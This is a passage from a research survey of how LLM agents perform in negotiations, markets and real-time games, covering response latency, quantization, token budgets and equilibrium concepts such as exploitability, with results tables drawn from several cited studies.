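The loss from delay depends on the assumed discount factors. Three rounds between language models may take less than a minute, which would cost a real company almost nothing, and Liang and Xu present the discounted figure as a stress test. The weaker models' mistakes would lose money however fast they negotiated. In 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations, the agents agreed to a contract that lost money for one side, although the prompt told them to reject such contracts, while the strongest tier of models never agreed to one.

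### Stronger models and larger budgets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents in a market for real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded on their behalf without consulting them. The company ran four versions of the market at once. The employees exchanged goods based on the deals from one version, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. Those agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other versions, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

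People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

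The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, which could easily be chance. If the models cost the same, choosing Haiku wasn't a best response, but people who don't notice the loss have no reason to switch.

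A stronger model doesn't always get the larger share of the surplus. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. But Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the study, kept only 27% when it sold to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google.

Anthropic varied the model rather than each agent's inference budget, so its results don't show how a larger budget affects outcomes. Researchers have to hold the model fixed to measure that. When Liang and Xu raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.2, the agents agreed sooner and kept more of the surplus after delay, but the buyer's share didn't change significantly. However, both sides had the same effort setting, so neither had an advantage. Liu and colleagues come closer to testing unequal budgets, because one Gemini agent simulated its opponent while the other negotiated normally. The simulating agent,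 with 11 times the baseline tokens, earned more, but it also had a procedure for using them that its opponent lacked.

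## Games that continue while the agents think

In a fast market or a video game, the situation changes while an agent is still thinking, so extra computation can make a good answer worse. A cap on steps limits how good an answer can be, but it doesn't reduce the value of an answer found within the cap. When one Gemini agent simulated its opponent before each offer, the other side waited until it finished. The delivery companies had a deadline, but their deliveries stayed the same while they computed.

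*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models delay as a change in the payoff. Suppose an agent sees the state $s_t$ at time $t$ and takes Δ seconds to choose action $a$. If the game pauses while the agent thinks, the payoff is $R(a, s_t)$. If the game continues, the payoff is $R(a, s_{t+\Delta})$, so a best response to $s_t$ may be a poor one by the time it takes effect.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) records an example from Snake, in which the snake moved one square every 667 milliseconds. A model chose to turn left, which was safe when it saw the board, but its reply took 824 milliseconds. By then the snake had moved down a square, and the turn led it into a deadly object.

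### When a rough answer beats an accurate one

Suppose an intruder stands behind one of two doors, and an agent earns 1 if it picks the door the intruder is behind at the moment the agent acts. A fast program answers in one second and identifies the intruder's position correctly 80% of the time. A slow program takes five seconds and always correctly identifies where the intruder was when the program started. The table shows how often each program succeeds.

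| | Intruder stays put | 2% chance of switching doors each second | 10% chance each second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast program | 80% | 79% | 74% |
| Slow program | 100% | 91% | 66% |

The slow program is better if the intruder rarely moves. If the intruder has a 10% chance of moving each second, the fast program does better despite its errors, because the slow program acts on information that is five seconds old.

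### Choosing when to act

If several agents want the same prize, the best time to act also depends on when the others act. *Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* (Karzand and Varshney, 2015) models two traders who receive a noisy signal about whether to buy or sell. Waiting makes the signal more accurate, but only the first to trade can profit.

Suppose a correct trade earns 10, a wrong one loses 10, and each trade has a fee of 2. If both traders trade at the same moment, they split the gain or loss but each pay the full fee. A trader that comes second doesn't trade and gets 0.

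| Time waited | Accuracy | Expected payoff if first | Expected payoff if tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 55% | −1 | −1.5 |
| 2 ms | 65% | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 ms | 75% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 ms | 80% | 4 | 1 |

If neither trader randomizes, the only equilibria have one trader act after 2 ms and the other plan to act after 3 ms. The slower trader never trades, but its plan stops the faster trader from waiting longer. If both waited 4 ms, each would expect to earn 1, but either could then earn 3 by acting a millisecond earlier. Competition therefore makes the winning trade less accurate than it could be. With a fee of 1.2, both traders would act after 2 ms and share a smaller profit.

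This analysis assumes that time moves in fixed steps. Karzand and Varshney note that if traders can act at any instant, each may keep trying to act just before the other, and they may never settle. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges collect orders and process them together, for example every tenth of a second. In a letter to the US derivatives regulator, Budish and colleagues argue that the design of continuous markets implicitly assumes infinitely fast computers.

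### Giving up precision for speed

Kang and colleagues tested how much accuracy a language model should give up to answer sooner. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in two simulated settings:

- In the trading test, agents traded Nvidia and Amazon shares using prices from one day in August 2024. The simulated exchange gave better prices to agents that responded sooner.
- In the fighting test, models controlled characters in *Street Fighter* while the game kept running.

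The FPX method changes how many bits the model uses for each number in its calculations. Using 8 bits instead of 16 can halve the response time with little loss of quality. Using 4 bits is faster still but often ruins the answers. FPX measures how much each layer's output changes at 4 bits, switches the least affected layers to 4 bits and keeps the rest at 8. The developer chooses what share of layers to switch.

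| Layers at 4 bits | Trading response time (14B model) | Daily return | Fighting response time (3B model) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 801 ms | 23.14% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.52% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | – | – | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.93% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |

The win rates are against the same 3B model running at 16 bits. The best setting was 20% for trading and 30% for fighting, and both tasks also required the right model size. A 7B model answered trading prompts in 386 ms but lost 7.25% because it traded badly. In *Street Fighter*, a 1.5B model answered in 142 ms but had a lower rating than the 3B model. The game can process only about five actions per second, so responding in less than 200 ms brings no benefit.

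The exact settings are uncertain because, with 40 matches per pairing, win rates of 77.5% and 80% differ by a single match, and the trading results come from one day. The collapse at 60% is much clearer. Seven of the tenth-of-a-second auctions that Budish and colleagues propose would pass before even the best trading agent answered.

### How a slow rival raises an agent's score

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, tested models in a four-player shooting game. In the competitive version, 75% of a player's score depends on how many opponents it defeats and 25% on how long it survives. The researchers first made the game wait for every model to answer, then ran it in real time with an update every 250 or 40 milliseconds. If a model had no new action ready, its character did nothing.

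| Model | Median response time | Game waits | 250 ms updates | 40 ms updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,235 ms | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,459 ms | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,861 ms | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97 ms | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 ms | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

At the faster speed, the game typically updated about 36 times before GPT-5.4 answered, even with reasoning switched off for every model. GPT-5.4's lead over Gemma 4 E4B shrank from 0.47 to 0.22.

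The smallest models kept their scores mainly because those scores were already low. In a second tournament, the score of a program that acted at random rose from 0.09 to 0.12 when the game switched to 40 ms updates, much like Qwen3.5-9B's score in the table. When the small models played alone, without rivals to slow down, their scores fell to zero.

A simple rule-based program in the second tournament shows the change in relative advantage more clearly. Its competitive score rose from 0.25 to 0.31, while Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 0.45 to 0.25 and Gemma 4 31B's from 0.43 to 0.25. The program's score in a cooperative version without rivals stayed at 0.33 to 0.34 at every speed, so it gained because its opponents acted too late, not because it played better. A developer can therefore benefit from a rival's delay as well as from its own agent's speed.

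Models also differ in skill, so Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of delay by adding it to a single model. Against the rule-based program, with updates every 250 ms, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.38 without extra delay, 0.21 with one extra second and 0.16 with three. Methods that improved decisions could also backfire by adding delay. Having one copy of Gemini control all four characters helped them cooperate when the game paused for each decision, but it took about 1.5 times as long and brought little or no benefit when the game updated every 40 ms.

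### Elo per token

A developer deciding whether more thinking is worth the delay needs to know how much it improves the result. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) measure this with Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. They compare the best solutions that agents have found after using different numbers of tokens, and the higher-scoring solution wins.

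Their baseline agent starts afresh on each attempt and keeps its best one. If one player makes ten attempts and another makes one, the best of the eleven is equally likely to be any of them, so the first player wins with odds of 10 to 1. Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore adds 400 Elo, and each doubling adds about 120. If the attempts run one after another, going from one second to two adds as much Elo as going from ten seconds to twenty. The later doubling takes ten extra seconds instead of one, so it is much harder to justify when the game continues while the agent thinks.

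Liu and colleagues gave four coding agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 tasks. Several agents initially gained more than 400 Elo per tenfold increase in tokens, because they could build on earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four were gaining less than that across the tasks as a whole, so additional tokens would have been better used to start again than to continue. By contrast, top human contestants in programming contests kept improving for days.

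On a shape-packing task, Kimi K2.7 fell below the baseline rate after 38 million tokens. With 100 million tokens in total, three separate sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo and ten short ones by 355, equivalent to win rates of about 82% and 89%. Running the three sessions in parallel would also take roughly a third as long as the single session.

These agents never played against each other. Their ratings measure how much a solution improves with more tokens when lateness has no penalty and no rival responds. If two players both use ten times as many tokens, they can't each gain 400 Elo over the other.

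### Fast players with slow teachers

Pan and colleagues tested models in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. When the games paused for each answer, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of actions, in five of the six. But GPT-6.1-sol took an average of 19 seconds to respond, compared with Jev's half a second, and when the games kept running it averaged only 1.51 points out of 100, while Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone wasn't enough to do well. Another model answered in a quarter of a second but scored 7.42, and no model averaged more than 16.62.

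Pan and colleagues then used GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher between games:

1. Jev plays in real time, and the teacher studies its failures.
2. The teacher tries other actions in paused or slowed-down games and writes instructions.
3. Jev tests the instructions in real time, and the teacher revises them.
4. Jev adopts the final version only if it scores higher on separate tasks.

One instruction for Mario was to release the jump button before jumping again. Two rounds of teaching raised Jev's average to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. Practice seems to matter, because the average after one round was 13.08 with instructions based only on past failures, compared with 19.35 with the full method. The same instructions raised another model, StartLux 4B, from 12.22 to 25.05.

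The slow computation happens before play, as with the delivery companies' strategy tables. The teacher must be able to pause and replay the game, and an opponent that changes its strategy between games could make the instructions obsolete.

Other systems run slow and fast reasoning at the same time. AgileThinker, from *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), did better than either kind of reasoning alone as tasks became harder and faster. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), a background process sets a course, such as turning towards an enemy, and a faster routine chooses the action for each frame.

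### Training under a clock

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to decide when to stop reasoning. They used Qwen3-4B in Snake and Frogger, where a frog has to cross a road without being hit. The games advanced after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model had chosen an action. The table shows the share of games won on a Frogger task the models hadn't trained on.

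| Tokens per game update | Trained in paused games | Hard cap for each action | Trained under a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

With 50 tokens per update, the model trained in paused games always lost because it was still thinking when a car hit its frog. The model with a hard cap always acted in time, but made a fatal move in 75.8% of games. The cap forced it to act at every update, even when the frog could safely have waited. The model trained under a clock could keep thinking for several updates if it judged the delay worthwhile.

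The model trained on games that kept running while it reasoned. It saw each new state before it had finished reasoning, and the games started slow and gradually sped up. On the Snake tasks used for training, seeing new states while reasoning helped most at 200 tokens per update, raising the score from 0.56 to 0.94. Gradually speeding up the games helped most at 100 tokens per update, raising the score from 0.57 to 0.90.

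Schneider and colleagues also applied AgileThinker to the model trained in paused games, which then averaged only 18% of the available reward on new tasks, compared with 83% for the model trained under a clock. However, the cars in Frogger follow fixed paths, whereas a human or AI opponent could learn when an agent tends to think for a long time and attack then.

### What an equilibrium must include

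In a game with a running clock, a strategy must specify when an agent stops thinking as well as what it does. Each player's payoff can depend on everyone's response times, as Halpern and Pass's machine games allow. The rules must also specify what happens while an agent is thinking. In ROAR the agent's character stands still, whereas in Pan and colleagues' games its last action continues.

An equilibrium can also depend on how fast the players' computers are. Halpern and Pass, in *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), call an equilibrium robust if it remains an equilibrium after any speed-up of those computers up to a given limit. The equilibria in the trading example can fail this test. Suppose the trader that planned to act second buys equipment that makes it 65% accurate after 1 ms instead of 2. It can now earn 1 instead of 0 by trading first, so the original strategies are no longer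 an equilibrium.

A game with a limited number of updates and finitely many possible observations and actions has an equilibrium as long as randomising takes no time. But if tossing a coin delays an agent by one update, and one update can decide who wins, the players may face the same problem as Alice and Bob.

Receiving information late can be less harmful than acting late. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) studies games of infinite length in which players know the current state but receive other signals, such as news of a deviation, after a limited delay. Under certain conditions on payoffs, the equilibrium outcomes of the game without delays can still be reached in equilibrium, because players can punish a deviation later. Being able to punish later doesn't help an agent whose own move arrives after the state has changed.

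### Win rates and exploitability

None of the real-time or Elo-per-token experiments measured exploitability. Kang and colleagues reported returns, win rates and ratings, and Wang and colleagues reported game scores. Liu and colleagues rated solutions to separate tasks. Pan, Schneider and their colleagues scored single players.

An agent can win every time and still be far from a best response. In the trading example, a trader that acts after 2 ms earns 1 per trade and always beats a rival that acts after 4 ms. The trader would earn 3 by waiting one more millisecond.

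Some results give a minimum for what an agent could gain by switching settings. In *Street Fighter*, the 3B model running entirely at 8 bits could have raised its win rate from 72.5% to 80% by moving 30% of its layers to 4 bits, although the difference is only three matches. In ROAR, removing an extra second of delay raised Qwen3.5-27B's score against the rule-based program by 0.17. Both comparisons cover only a few settings against one fixed opponent. If the opponent in *Street Fighter* also switched to the faster setting, the two agents would be evenly matched, and a different setting might be the best response. To estimate exploitability, researchers would have to fix the other players' strategies, search for an agent's best combination of actions and response times, and repeat the search for every other player.
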